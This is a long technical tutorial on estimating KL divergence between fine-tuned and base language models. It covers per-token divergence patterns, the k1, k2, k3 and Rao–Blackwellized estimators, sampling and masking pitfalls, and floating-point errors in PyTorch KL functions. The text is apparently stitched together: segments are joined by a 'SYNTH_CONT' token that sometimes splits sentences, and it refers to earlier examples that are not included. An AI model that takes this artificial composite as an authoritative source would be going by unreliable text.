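Most of the inserted tokens would look ordinary to a reader. At positions where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1, more than 80% of the DAPO model's most probable tokens were already among the pretrained model's top three, and about 30% ranked first. A count of token flips would exclude that 30%, even though the probabilities had changed substantially.

The experiment used difficult mathematics problems, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Replacing a few dozen tokens in a recipe or a cover letter might change little except the wording.

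### Branching words in a compressed model

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between reasoning words and routine tokens, but in models compressed by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The researchers gave a full-precision reasoning model and its 3-bit version the same preceding text on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and computed KL(full precision‖quantized) at every position. They averaged the values for each token that the quantized model had produced at least 50 times.

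The 20 tokens with the highest average KL included "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", which often open a new line of reasoning. Mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest averages. Divergence had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full-precision model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

After 3-bit quantization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 139 problems, up from 19. Lowering the logits of 50 hand-picked hesitation words reduced this number to 58. Tokens with low KL divergence also mattered. Lowering the logits of the 50 tokens with the lowest KL made responses up to 41% longer and reduced accuracy by up to 9.5%.

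A short window would miss most of these decisions, because a reasoning model can write "Wait" at any point. The 3-bit version of the small model averaged 23,400 tokens per response on MATH-500, compared with 5,200 at full precision. The first 64 tokens are less than 0.3% of a 23,400-token response.

The link with uncertainty may only partly carry over to fine-tuning. Quantization disturbs the weights without any training goal, and a small disturbance most easily changes a choice that was already close. *Nudging* (2024) compared three pretrained models, including Llama-2-70b, with their chat versions and found that they disagreed on the most probable token more often where the pretrained model was uncertain. SimpleRL's large changes also fell mostly at uncertain positions. DAPO, however, changed many predictions that the pretrained model had been confident about. Scoring only the uncertain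 positions would save time but miss those changes.

### When a short window is informative

A short window works best when a fine-tune changes a decision the model makes at the start of its response and then follows, such as refusing a request, choosing a language or adding a greeting. If the fine-tuned and base models continue in nearly the same way when given the same opening, most of the divergence will fall inside the window.

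The purpose of a fine-tune is not enough to predict where in a response the models will differ. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a safety system that first assesses a request and then decides how to respond. The KL between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a reasoning model for safety, divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. Both are safety fine-tunes, like the chat models in the 2024 study, but a window of a few tokens would miss much of what the fine-tuning changed.

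The reference model also affects the shape of the curve. When *ShallowDefend* compared the same two versions with the base model, both differed sharply from it at the first token, because the base model starts to answer immediately instead of assessing the request. An early peak relative to the base model comes from the response format the two versions share, not from the safety training that distinguishes them.

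It helps to score a sample of complete responses before choosing a window. If the first 64 tokens contain 95% of the full-sequence KL on that sample, measuring only those tokens may be good enough for repeated checks of the same fine-tune on similar prompts. The result is still a lower bound on the full-sequence KL, and the 95% may not hold after further training or on other prompts.

### Finding a few decisive tokens

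Suppose that, at the hundreds digit in the sum above, a fine-tune raises the probability of 6 from 0.1 to 0.9, and both models put the remaining probability on 8. This position contributes 1.76 nats to the KL divergence. Averaged over a 1,000-token response, that is only 0.0018 nats per token, even though the model now usually gets the digit right and previously usually got it wrong.

The full-sequence total preserves that contribution, but it can be the same for one large change as for many small ones. For example, three fine-tunes whose responses all have 1,000 tokens can each total 5 nats per response. The first adds 0.005 nats at every position. The second adds 0.25 nats at each of the first 20 positions and nothing afterwards. The third adds 0.25 nats at each of 20 positions chosen at random in each response.

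| Summary | Even | Opening only | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence KL (nats) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean per-token KL | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Average KL within the first 20 tokens | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Average KL at position 500 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 95th percentile of per-token KL | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 99th percentile of per-token KL | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of tokens above 0.1 nats | 0% | 2% | 2% |

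We need two kinds of summary to tell the three fine-tunes apart. A position curve, which plots the average per-token KL at each position, identifies the fine-tune that changes only the opening. It can't separate the even fine-tune from the scattered one, because averaging over many responses smooths out peaks that fall in different places. The 99th percentile of per-token KL and the share of tokens above a threshold separate those two, but they contain no information about position.

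Position curves should count tokens from the start of the response, at least for judging a window, and should show how many responses reach each position. *SAVeR²* averages over only the responses that reach each position, as is common. In the earlier example where the models differ only in when they stop, such a curve would be flat at 0.0039 nats, even though only 36% of the fine-tuned model's responses reach position 51. Counting finished responses as zero instead gives a curve that falls with position and sums to the full-sequence KL.

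It helps to report the 99.9th percentile and the largest value in each response as well, because lower percentiles can miss rare changes. In the table, the 95th percentile misses changes that affect 2% of tokens, and the 99th would miss a single decisive digit in 1,000. *Sparse but Critical* found that the 95th and 99th percentiles of JS divergence grew faster than the lower ones during DAPO training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It also found, in comparing two versions of that recipe, that a tighter limit on each update changed fewer positions but produced higher extreme values. Ranking the two versions by the share of changed tokens would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by the upper percentiles.

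The share of tokens above a threshold is meaningful only if the report states the threshold and which divergence it uses. In the Yes/No example, the same change is barely above 0.1 nats in JS but well above it in KL. Reporting the share at two or three thresholds shows whether the result depends on the threshold chosen.

The experimenter should also read the text around the highest values. A peak may come from a greeting, a synonym or the digit that determines the answer, all of which can have the same divergence. If the cause isn't obvious, the experimenter can replace the token at the peak with the other model's choice, let the original model finish the response several times, and count how often the final answer changes.

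## Estimating full-sequence KL from samples

Researchers estimate full-sequence KL from samples because there are too many possible responses to sum over. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^103 possible 20-token responses. Exact algorithms exist for some much simpler models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but Amini and colleagues do not expect one for neural language models. Researchers use several formulas to estimate KL from sampled responses, and these can give very different results on the same responses.

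### Three formulas based on the log-ratio

Let y be a response sampled from the fine-tuned model p, and let u = ln( p(y)/q(y) ) be its log-ratio, where q is the base model. The plain estimator, k1, is u. KL(p||q) is defined as the average of u over the fine-tuned model's responses, so k1 is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. But u is negative for any response that is more likely under the base model, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL can't be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would introduce an upward bias.

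Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposes two alternatives. Both use the ratio the other way up, r = q(y)/p(y) = e^(−u). As long as the fine-tuned model can produce everything the base model can, the average of r over the fine-tuned model's responses is exactly 1:

sum over y of p(y) · q(y)/p(y) = sum over y of q(y) = 1

The series expansion of e^(−u) is 1 − u + u²/2 − …. Since the average of e^(−u) must be 1, the average of u is close to the average of u²/2 when u is small. This gives the second estimator, k2 = u²/2, which is never negative and is nearly unbiased if the two models are close.

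The third estimator adds r − 1 to the log-ratio:

k3 = r − 1 − ln r = u + (r − 1)

k3 has the same average as k1 because r − 1 averages zero. It is never negative, because ln r is never greater than r − 1. It can also vary less than k1, because r − 1 is negative whenever u is positive and so partly cancels u. Statisticians call a correction term like r − 1 a control variate.

Schulman tested the three formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation for a single sample was 20 times the KL with k1 and 1.42 times with k2 and k3. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to 10% of the KL would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. For distributions of this kind, k2's relative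 error is half the KL, so at a true KL of 6.76 nats its average estimate would be about 30 nats.

Amini and colleagues derive how the control variate changes the variance. Their formula implies that k3 has lower variance than k1 only if the variance of r is less than 2 × (KL(p||q) + KL(q||p)). For Schulman's normal distributions, this holds only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats. A full-sequence KL can easily exceed that, even when the models differ very little at each token.

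### Adding up exact per-token KLs

The fourth estimator also starts with a response sampled from the fine-tuned model. At each position, the experimenter computes the exact KL between the two models' full next-token distributions, then sums these values to get the estimate. By the chain rule, its average over sampled responses is the full-sequence KL. The estimate can't be negative because every value in the sum is zero or greater.

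Amini and colleagues call this the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after a general technique that reduces variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the information. Here, the estimator replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the average log-ratio over all the tokens the model could have sampled at that point, so the only remaining randomness is in the preceding text.

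Summing over the vocabulary takes little computation compared with generating a token, and Amini and colleagues show that the total running time is of the same order as for k1. But the Rao–Blackwellized estimator needs the full next-token distributions from both models, while the other three need only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose the fine-tuned and base models both answer Yes or No, and sometimes add an apology after No but never after Yes. As in the earlier example, the fine-tuned model says Yes with probability 0.5 and the base model with probability 0.9. After No, the fine-tuned model apologises with probability 0.8 and the base model with probability 0.5. The three possible responses are Yes, No, and No with an apology, and the true KL(p||q) is 0.607 nats.

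| | Yes | No, with apology | No alone | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, fine-tuned model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |
| Probability, base model | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| k1 | −0.588 | 2.079 | 0.693 | 0.607 | 1.258 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 2.162 | 0.240 | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 1.204 | 0.193 | 0.607 | 0.488 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.607 | 0.096 |

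Here k2 is 61% too high on average, and more samples would not fix this. The other three estimators are unbiased, but their variances differ widely. To bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.05 nats, you would need about 630 responses with k1, 95 with k3 and 4 with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. About 7% of ten-response averages of k1 would be negative.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator never has higher variance than k1 at a single position, but its sum over positions can, although Amini and colleagues state otherwise. Suppose that both models now stop after No, while after Yes the fine-tuned model always adds an explanation and the base model does so one time in nine. The fine-tuned model gives each of its two possible responses probability 0.5, and the base model gives each of them 0.1. The log-ratio is therefore always ln 5, or 1.609 nats, and k1 has zero variance. The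 Rao–Blackwellized estimator does vary, giving 2.708 nats for Yes with an explanation and 0.511 for No. The proof by Amini and colleagues replaces separately drawn responses, one for each position, with a single response, which ignores correlations between positions. In this example, a high log-ratio at the second position exactly offsets a low one at the first. Such close cancellation is probably rare in real models, but lower variance isn't guaranteed, so it is worth checking.

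### The test on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on the film-review fine-tune mentioned earlier. The base model was a GPT-2 that already wrote film reviews. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. A sentiment classifier chose the more positive review in each pair as the preferred one. To estimate the KL, they used the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 real reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the fine-tuned model. They then split these into groups of 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt and measured how much the estimates varied between groups.

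| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole sequences | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate with tuned weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The ± values are standard deviations of the average over all 512 prompts, so the first column, with one response per prompt, uses 512 responses. For a single response, k1's standard deviation would be about 3.6 nats, more than half the KL. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator was as precise with five responses per prompt as k1 was with ten. The estimator in the third row multiplies r − 1 by a weight chosen from 1,000 samples to minimise the variance, but it did no better than k1.

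The ± values also leave out uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Every estimate used the same 512 prompts, so the values reflect only variation in the sampled responses.

### Why k3 failed

k3 has trouble with rare responses that are far more likely under the base model than under the fine-tuned model. Suppose the base model reviews the film negatively half the time and the fine-tuned model does so only once in 10,000 reviews, and that they otherwise write alike. The true KL is 0.692 nats. For a favourable review, r is about 0.5 and k3 is 0.193. For a negative review, r is 5,000 and k3 is about 4,990. These values average out to 0.692, but only over a very large number of responses.

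In a sample of 1,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that none is negative. If none is, the k3 estimate is 0.193, less than a third of the true value. Every response then contributes the same value, so the sample standard deviation is zero and the estimate looks perfectly precise. If exactly one response is negative, the k3 estimate jumps to 5.18. The k1 estimate changes much less, from 0.693 to 0.684, because k1 uses only the logarithm of the ratio.

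This matches the GPT-2 experiment, where the extreme values of r came from negative reviews to which the base model assigned fairly high probability, and the estimates varied most for neutral and negative prompts. A typical response with a log-ratio of 6.76 has an r of about 0.001, so its k3 is about 5.76. The other nat has to come from rare responses with a very large r. The reported averages imply that r averaged 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing r, but sampling too few of these rare responses would also lower the average.

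An experimenter can check for this by averaging r over the sample. If the average is far from 1, the k3 estimate isn't reliable. An average close to 1 is reassuring only if it doesn't come mostly from a few responses.

### Whole-sequence and per-token k3

Software often computes k3 for each token and sums r_t − 1 − ln r_t over the response, where r_t is the base model's probability for a token divided by the fine-tuned model's. This sum is also an unbiased estimate of the full-sequence KL, because r_t averages 1 when tokens are sampled from the fine-tuned model. In the Yes/No example, its standard deviation is 0.418, lower than the 0.488 for whole-sequence k3.

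Whole-sequence and per-token k3 can differ greatly on long responses. If the base model gives every token of a 100-token response 10% more probability than the fine-tuned model does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and whole-sequence k3 is almost as large. Per-token k3 adds up to 0.47 because it never multiplies the token ratios together.

The poor GPT-2 result is for k3 on whole sequences, so it doesn't show that the per-token version fails. Shah and colleagues use the per-token version in their training experiments. But a single token can still cause the same problem. If the fine-tuned model gives a token probability 0.0001 and the base model gives it 0.5, per-token k3 jumps to nearly 5,000 on the rare occasions when the fine-tuned model samples that token. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator avoids this jump because it includes the token every time a sample reaches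 that position, weighted by its probability of 0.0001.

A report that gives a "k3" estimate should state which version it used and whether the result is a total or a per-token mean.

### Whose text the estimate needs

All four formulas require responses sampled from the first model in the KL. With the base model's responses instead, the average of k1 in the Yes/No example becomes −0.390, which is −KL(q||p). A clearly negative average over many responses therefore suggests that the text came from the wrong model. The average of k3 becomes 0.261, which is neither KL(p||q), at 0.607, nor KL(q||p), at 0.390. This value doesn't reveal the mistake, because k3 is positive on any text. To estimate KL on base outputs, the experimenter must both sample from the base model and swap p and q in the formula.

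PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* function computes per-token k3 from two sets of log-probabilities. According to a warning in its documentation, the result is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the model that produced the second set, and on other text the output is still never negative but does not estimate the KL in either direction.

Fixed text from a dataset has the same problem. If people or a third model wrote the responses, the average log-ratio measures how much better the fine-tuned model predicts them than the base model does. On the fine-tuning data, this is the reduction in training loss per response. It can be hundreds of nats even if the fine-tuned model would almost never write those responses.

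Responses saved from an earlier model p_old, generated at a previous stage of training, also need a correction. The average of ln(p/q) over these responses estimates KL(p_old||q) − KL(p_old||p), which can be well below the current KL(p||q) and even negative. Weighting each response by p(y)/p_old(y) removes the bias, but each weight is a product of per-token ratios and can become very large. If the current model gives every token in a 1,000-token response 1.01 times the probability that the old model did, the weight for that response is about 21,000. A few responses can then dominate the average, as they can with whole-sequence k3.

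Training logs can contain a related error. Amini and colleagues examine the formula that open-source libraries use with PPO, a common RL algorithm. The formula weights the responses correctly but uses the old model's log-ratio, ln(p_old/q). Its average is therefore KL(p||q) − KL(p||p_old), which is too low by the amount the model has moved since the responses were generated. PPO keeps that movement small at each update, so the formula is workable for training. For a final measurement, generating new responses with the finished model is simpler.

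Sampler settings change the distribution the text comes from. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. If the experimenter samples this way but scores the text with the full distributions, the average log-ratio does not estimate the KL between the full models or between the truncated ones. The simplest solution is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation.

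### Estimating the value and training on it

A good estimate of the KL does not necessarily give a good gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. Shah and colleagues compare per-token k1 and k3, each either subtracted from the reward or added directly to the loss. Both estimate the KL without bias, but only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the full-sequence KL. Changing the weights also changes which responses the model writes, and differentiating an estimator in the loss misses this effect because the responses have already been sampled. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages exactly zero, so it adds noise without limiting how far the model moves. In RL runs on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse. Training was stable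 with k3 in the loss, which GRPO popularised, but k1 in the reward gave better models. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward scored higher than the one trained with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on three college science tests.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator needs its own gradient formula for the same reason. Amini and colleagues derive one and compare it with k1's gradient in RL on the film-review task, with five runs of each. Both the reward and the KL varied much less between runs with the new formula. They then trained 18 more models with each formula, using a range of penalty weights. Of the models with the best trade-offs between high reward and low KL, 76% were trained with the new formula. This is evidence that the formula improves training on one small model, and it is separate from the evidence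 that the estimator measures KL more precisely.

### Comparing many models with one set of text

Sampling takes a lot of compute when there are many models to compare. With 100 fine-tuned models, there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and every model has to score responses from all the others. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes an approximation that needs less compute, in which every model scores the same fixed set of prompt–response pairs once. A model's log-likelihood vector is the list of log-probabilities it assigns to those responses. The paper computes these vectors for 552 models on 10,000 prompt–response pairs.

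To compare two models, the method first subtracts each vector's own average from its entries. It then takes the squared distance between the two vectors and divides by twice the number of pairs, N:

KL(p||q) ≈ ‖ξ_p − ξ_q‖² / 2N

Here ξ_p and ξ_q are the vectors after subtraction, and the right-hand side is half the variance of the log-ratio over the fixed set. As with k2, the reasoning is that when two models are close, the KL is about half the average squared log-ratio. The average log-ratio is then so small that subtracting it hardly changes the result. If the fixed text comes from a distribution close to both models, averaging over it gives nearly the same answer as averaging over either model's own responses, so this method can use fixed text, unlike the four estimators above.

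The approximation depends on the models being close. In the Yes/No example, half the variance of the log-ratio is 0.79 on the fine-tuned model's responses and 0.20 on the base model's, while the true KLs are 0.607 and 0.390. The formula also gives one number for both directions, so it can't show whether a fine-tuned model has mainly lost old behaviour or gained new behaviour.

Oyama and colleagues checked the method against k1 estimates from sampled responses, averaging the two directions of KL for each pair of models. For eight chat models and 10,000 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that both methods rank the pairs identically. In a larger test with 24 models and 1,000 prompts, it was 0.83. The correlation was 0.91 for pairs from the same model family and 0.78 for pairs from different families, as expected if the method works best for similar models. When they kept the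 two directions separate, the overall correlation fell to 0.71.

These results probably overstate how well the method works with an arbitrary dataset, because the fixed set in both tests consisted of responses from the models being compared. The k1 estimates were also an imperfect reference, because the researchers used top-p sampling and stopped responses at 768 tokens. A high rank correlation shows that the order of the pairs is about right, but not that the values in nats are accurate. The method is therefore better suited to ranking many fine-tunes of one base model than to reporting how far any of them has drifted. An experimenter could use it to choose a few fine-tunes and then measure those by sampling.

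The paper also works out how to divide a fixed number of responses among prompts, and the same calculation applies to k1. With N prompts and M responses to each, the variance of the estimate is B/N + W/(NM), where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. If the total NM is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible. Sampling one response to each of 5,000 prompts is therefore better than sampling ten responses to each of 500, provided that enough prompts of the right kind are available.

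## Running the measurement without numerical or storage errors

The procedure below uses the Rao–Blackwellized estimator to measure KL on fine-tuned outputs. Swapping the two models throughout gives KL on base outputs.

1. Choose two sets of prompts, one from the new task and one from general use, and leave out any that appeared in the fine-tuning data.
2. Wrap each prompt in the same chat template for both models. A chat template adds the markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins.
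3. Sample a response from the fine-tuned model at temperature 1, with top-p, top-k and repetition penalties switched off, until it produces the end token. Set a high generation limit. Save the token numbers, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently.
4. Feed the prompt and response to both models and record the logits at every position.
5. Mask the prompt, so that only predictions of response tokens count. Include the prediction of the end token and exclude any padding after it.
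6. If the model writes out its reasoning first, label each token as reasoning or final answer.
7. At each position, sum over the whole vocabulary to get the per-token KL.
8. For each prompt set, report the mean total, the per-token mean, the position curve and the share of responses that reached the generation limit.
9. Resample the prompts to get a confidence interval.

In pseudocode, counting positions from 1:

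```
for each prompt:
    x = apply_template(prompt)
    y = sample(fine_tuned, x, temperature=1, top_p=1, top_k=off, max_tokens=L)
    a = logits(fine_tuned, x + y)          # a[t] predicts token t+1
    b = logits(base, x + y)
    d = [kl_from_logits(a[t], b[t]) for t = len(x) to len(x)+len(y)-1]
    save d, sum(d), len(y), and whether y finishes with the end token

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw as many prompts as before, with replacement
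    record the mean of sum(d) over the drawn prompts
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded means
```

When the experimenter resamples prompts to compute a confidence interval, all responses to the same prompt should stay together, and so should near-duplicate prompts, such as ten questions about one contract. With 500 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 4 nats between them, the 95% interval is about ±0.35 nats. This interval can't account for a rare response that never appeared in the sample.

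### Which tokens to count

Using one template for both models ensures that any difference comes from their weights. If the fine-tuned model will also get a new system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, the experimenter can make a second measurement that includes the prompt's effect. In this measurement, each model gets its own system prompt and both score the same response.

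The output at the last prompt token predicts the first response token, so if the prompt has m tokens and the whole sequence has n, the positions to score are m to n − 1. A mask that starts one position late misses the first response token, where a new greeting or refusal would appear. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of quantized models, uses the m to n − 1 mask for its response-only measurements because prompt tokens would dilute the result. For a 50-token summary of a 1,000-token document, a per-token mean without the mask would mostly reflect how the two models differ in predicting the document.

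Software that processes several responses together pads the shorter ones to match the longest. Some setups use the end token as padding, so a mask that removes every padding token also removes each response's real end token.

The reasoning and answer parts add up to the total, but a small answer part doesn't mean the answers stayed the same. Suppose the reasoning ends in Yes with probability 0.9 under the fine-tuned model and 0.1 under the base model, and both models then copy the conclusion into the answer. All 1.76 nats fall in the reasoning part, although most of the answers have changed.

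### What other sampling settings do

Lowering the temperature of both models can increase or decrease the KL. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning lowers the probability of Yes from 0.9 to 0.5, the KL on fine-tuned outputs is 0.511 nats at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2 it rises to 4.80 nats, because the base model almost always outputs Yes while the fine-tuned model still does so half the time. If fine-tuning instead lowers the probability to 0.8, the same temperature change reduces the KL from 0.044 to 0.003 nats, because both models almost always output Yes at 0.2.

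Sampling at temperature 0.2 gives a valid measurement of drift at that temperature, provided that the experimenter divides both models' logits by 0.2 when sampling and when scoring. Sampling at 0.2 and scoring at 1 mixes two distributions. Suppose both models start with Yes 90% of the time and No 10% of the time. After Yes their continuations are identically distributed, and after No the KL between their continuations is 5 nats. The true KL is 0.5 nats, but text sampled at 0.2 almost never starts with No, so the estimate is close to zero. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes No and gives an estimate of exactly zero. If the 5 nats came after Yes instead, the true KL would be 4.5 nats and both estimates would be about 5.

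Applying top-p to both models during scoring as well can make the KL infinite. In the first example, a top-p of 0.9 leaves the base model with only Yes, while the fine-tuned model keeps both answers and can therefore give one that is impossible under the base model. If the deployed system uses top-p or top-k, total variation is a better measure of drift under those settings because it remains finite, at 0.5 in this example.

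### Rounding errors in PyTorch's KL functions

KL calculations can lose accuracy when two distributions are nearly equal, because the positive and negative terms almost cancel. Suppose the base model gives each of five tokens probability 0.2, and a fine-tune changes two of these to 0.201 and 0.199. The KL is 0.000005 nats. If the base model's log-probabilities are stored in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits, ln 0.2 becomes −1.609375 instead of −1.609438. Even if every other step is exact, this rounding lowers the result by 0.000063, giving a KL of −0.000058 nats. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the rounding error would be at most 0.00000006.

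Yang, Tang and colleagues tested PyTorch's two KL functions in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026). *kl_divergence* has a separate formula for each family of distributions, and they tested 18 of these formulas on 7.5 million generated pairs of distributions. *F.kl_div* takes two arrays of probabilities or log-probabilities, and they tested it on 942,200 generated batches of inputs. They included many pairs with very small KLs and found the correct answers using interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds.

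For one-variable distributions with ordinary parameters, 0.1% of the FP32 results from *kl_divergence* were off by at least 1% when the true KL was between 0.1 and 1 nat. That share rose to 86% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. About 30% of results were negative when the true KL was below 10⁻¹⁰. FP16 reached a similar error rate at a KL of about 10⁻³. Errors were about as common on a GPU as on a CPU.

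The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with quantized copies of itself on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. They ran the model in FP16 and varied only the precision of the KL calculation. The table shows the two 8-bit copies, which were closest to the original. One was made with GPTQ, a quantization method that adjusts weights to compensate for rounding, and the other with simple rounding.

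| Calculation | GPTQ: error in mean KL | GPTQ: negative tokens | Simple rounding: error in mean KL | Simple rounding: negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F.kl_div*, FP16 | −19.0% | 30.2% | −4.4% | 12.3% |
| Corrected *F.kl_div*, same FP16 probabilities | +16.5% | 16.9% | +4.4% | 7.5% |
| *F.kl_div*, FP32 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.02% |
| Recommended formula, from logits | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0% |

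The true means were 0.00045 nats per token for GPTQ and 0.0018 for simple rounding. The standard FP16 calculation was therefore too low by about 0.00008 nats per token in both cases, or 0.08 nats over 1,000 tokens. Correcting the function isn't enough (second row), because the softmax has already rounded the probabilities. *kl_divergence* did worse in FP16, returning infinity for more than 97% of tokens. About 38% of the probabilities were too small for the format and became zero.

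For the 4-bit and 3-bit copies, whose KLs were about 0.1 to 1 nat, `F.kl_div` in FP16 was within about 0.1% of the correct mean. Rounding errors depend on how close two distributions are, whatever made them differ, so they should affect light fine-tunes more than heavy ones. They can also distort a plot of KL by position wherever the models nearly agree.

Small errors can also change a ranking. When Yang and colleagues quantized one layer of the model at a time to 8 bits, the true KLs ranged from 0.000036 to 0.00026 nats. In FP16, *F.kl_div* gave a negative mean KL for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. In FP32, every method ranked all the layers correctly. FP16 is therefore a poor choice for the KL calculation when comparing several light fine-tunes.

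PyTorch users have reported negative KLs since 2019, and the usual advice is to replace them with zero. Doing so biases the average upwards, as it does with sampled estimates.

`F.kl_div` can give misleading results in two other ways. It takes the second model's log-probabilities as its first argument, so `F.kl_div(log q, p)` computes KL(p||q). Its "mean" setting divides by the number of tokens times the vocabulary size, rather than by the number of tokens alone. In FP16, this division made the result for both 8-bit copies exactly zero. It is safer to request the individual terms, sum them over the vocabulary and then apply the response mask.

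Rounding errors in the KL can also move a model during training. The researchers trained an exact copy of the Qwen model to match the original, with the KL as the only loss. The correct gradient is zero, but after 320 steps with PyTorch's function the copy was about 0.10 nats from the original on held-out text and had a different most probable token at 13% of positions. With the recommended formula, no weight changed. When they combined a KL penalty with an ordinary training task, the choice of formula made less difference than the random seed.

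### Calculating KL from logits

The formula that Yang and colleagues recommend starts from the logits and adds up terms that can't be negative. Let a_j be the fine-tuned model's logit for token j and b_j the base model's, and let r be the base model's most probable token. First compute the base model's probabilities q_j in FP64, a 64-bit format with about 16 digits. Then compute

δ_j = (a_j − b_j) − (a_r − b_r)

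Δ = ln( 1 + sum over j of q_j (e^δ_j − 1) )

w_j = δ_j − Δ

KL(p||q) = sum over j of q_j ( w_j e^w_j − (e^w_j − 1) )

Here w_j equals ln(p_j/q_j). The last line subtracts e^w_j − 1, which is the correction k3 uses, but applies it to the whole vocabulary instead of one sampled token. This leaves the total unchanged and makes every term zero or positive. In the five-token example, the two changed tokens contribute about 0.0000025 nats each and the others contribute nothing, so no large terms have to cancel.

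The code should use the library functions `expm1` for e^x − 1 and `log1p` for ln(1 + x), which stay accurate when x is small. When w_j is close to zero, it should compute the bracketed expression in the last line from its series, w²/2 + w³/3 + w⁴/8 + …. On an A100 GPU, the calculation took 72 milliseconds for 512 positions with a vocabulary of 151,936, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for PyTorch's function in BF16.

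A simpler option is to convert the logits to FP32 before the softmax and then use `F.kl_div`. This gave the correct mean KL for both 8-bit copies, although the KL values for 7.5% of tokens in the GPTQ copy were still off by at least 1%.

Logits can be converted to a more precise format without loss, but a less precise format rounds them, so the KL no longer compares the original models. BF16 is a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16 but fewer digits. For logits between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart in BF16 and 0.016 apart in FP16. When Yang and colleagues converted the FP16 logits to BF16, the reported KLs for the 8-bit copies were off by 31% to 124% with every formula, including their own. Their formula gave the right KL for the rounded logits, so its error came from the rounding.

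If the model itself runs in BF16, its logits already have this coarse spacing. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that the two most probable tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and text. A count of token flips then depends partly on how the software breaks ties. Running the output layer in FP32 avoids most of this problem.

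### Differences between runs of one model

The same weights can give different logits in two runs if the batch size or software differs, because this changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Yang and colleagues compared generating text one token at a time, as a chat system does, with processing the whole text at once. With the same Qwen model and text, the true KL between the two runs was about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token in FP32, 0.00002 in FP16 and 0.0011 in BF16. Switching to another implementation of attention, the part of the network that combines information across tokens, gave a KL of 0.039 nats in BF16 and changed the most probable token at 8% of positions.

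An error of 0.0011 nats per token would add up to 1.1 nats of apparent drift over a 1,000-token response, even though no weight had changed. With the other attention code, the apparent drift would be 39 nats. The experimenter should therefore score both models with the same code, precision and batch size, and should not reuse log-probabilities saved by the software that generated the response. Comparing the base model with itself under these settings should give exactly zero.

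Matching the settings doesn't remove all the rounding noise, because different weights produce different rounding errors. In BF16, a drift of about 0.001 nats per token or less may be mostly noise. To measure a change that small, the experimenter needs to run both the models and the KL calculation in FP32.

### Storing the distributions

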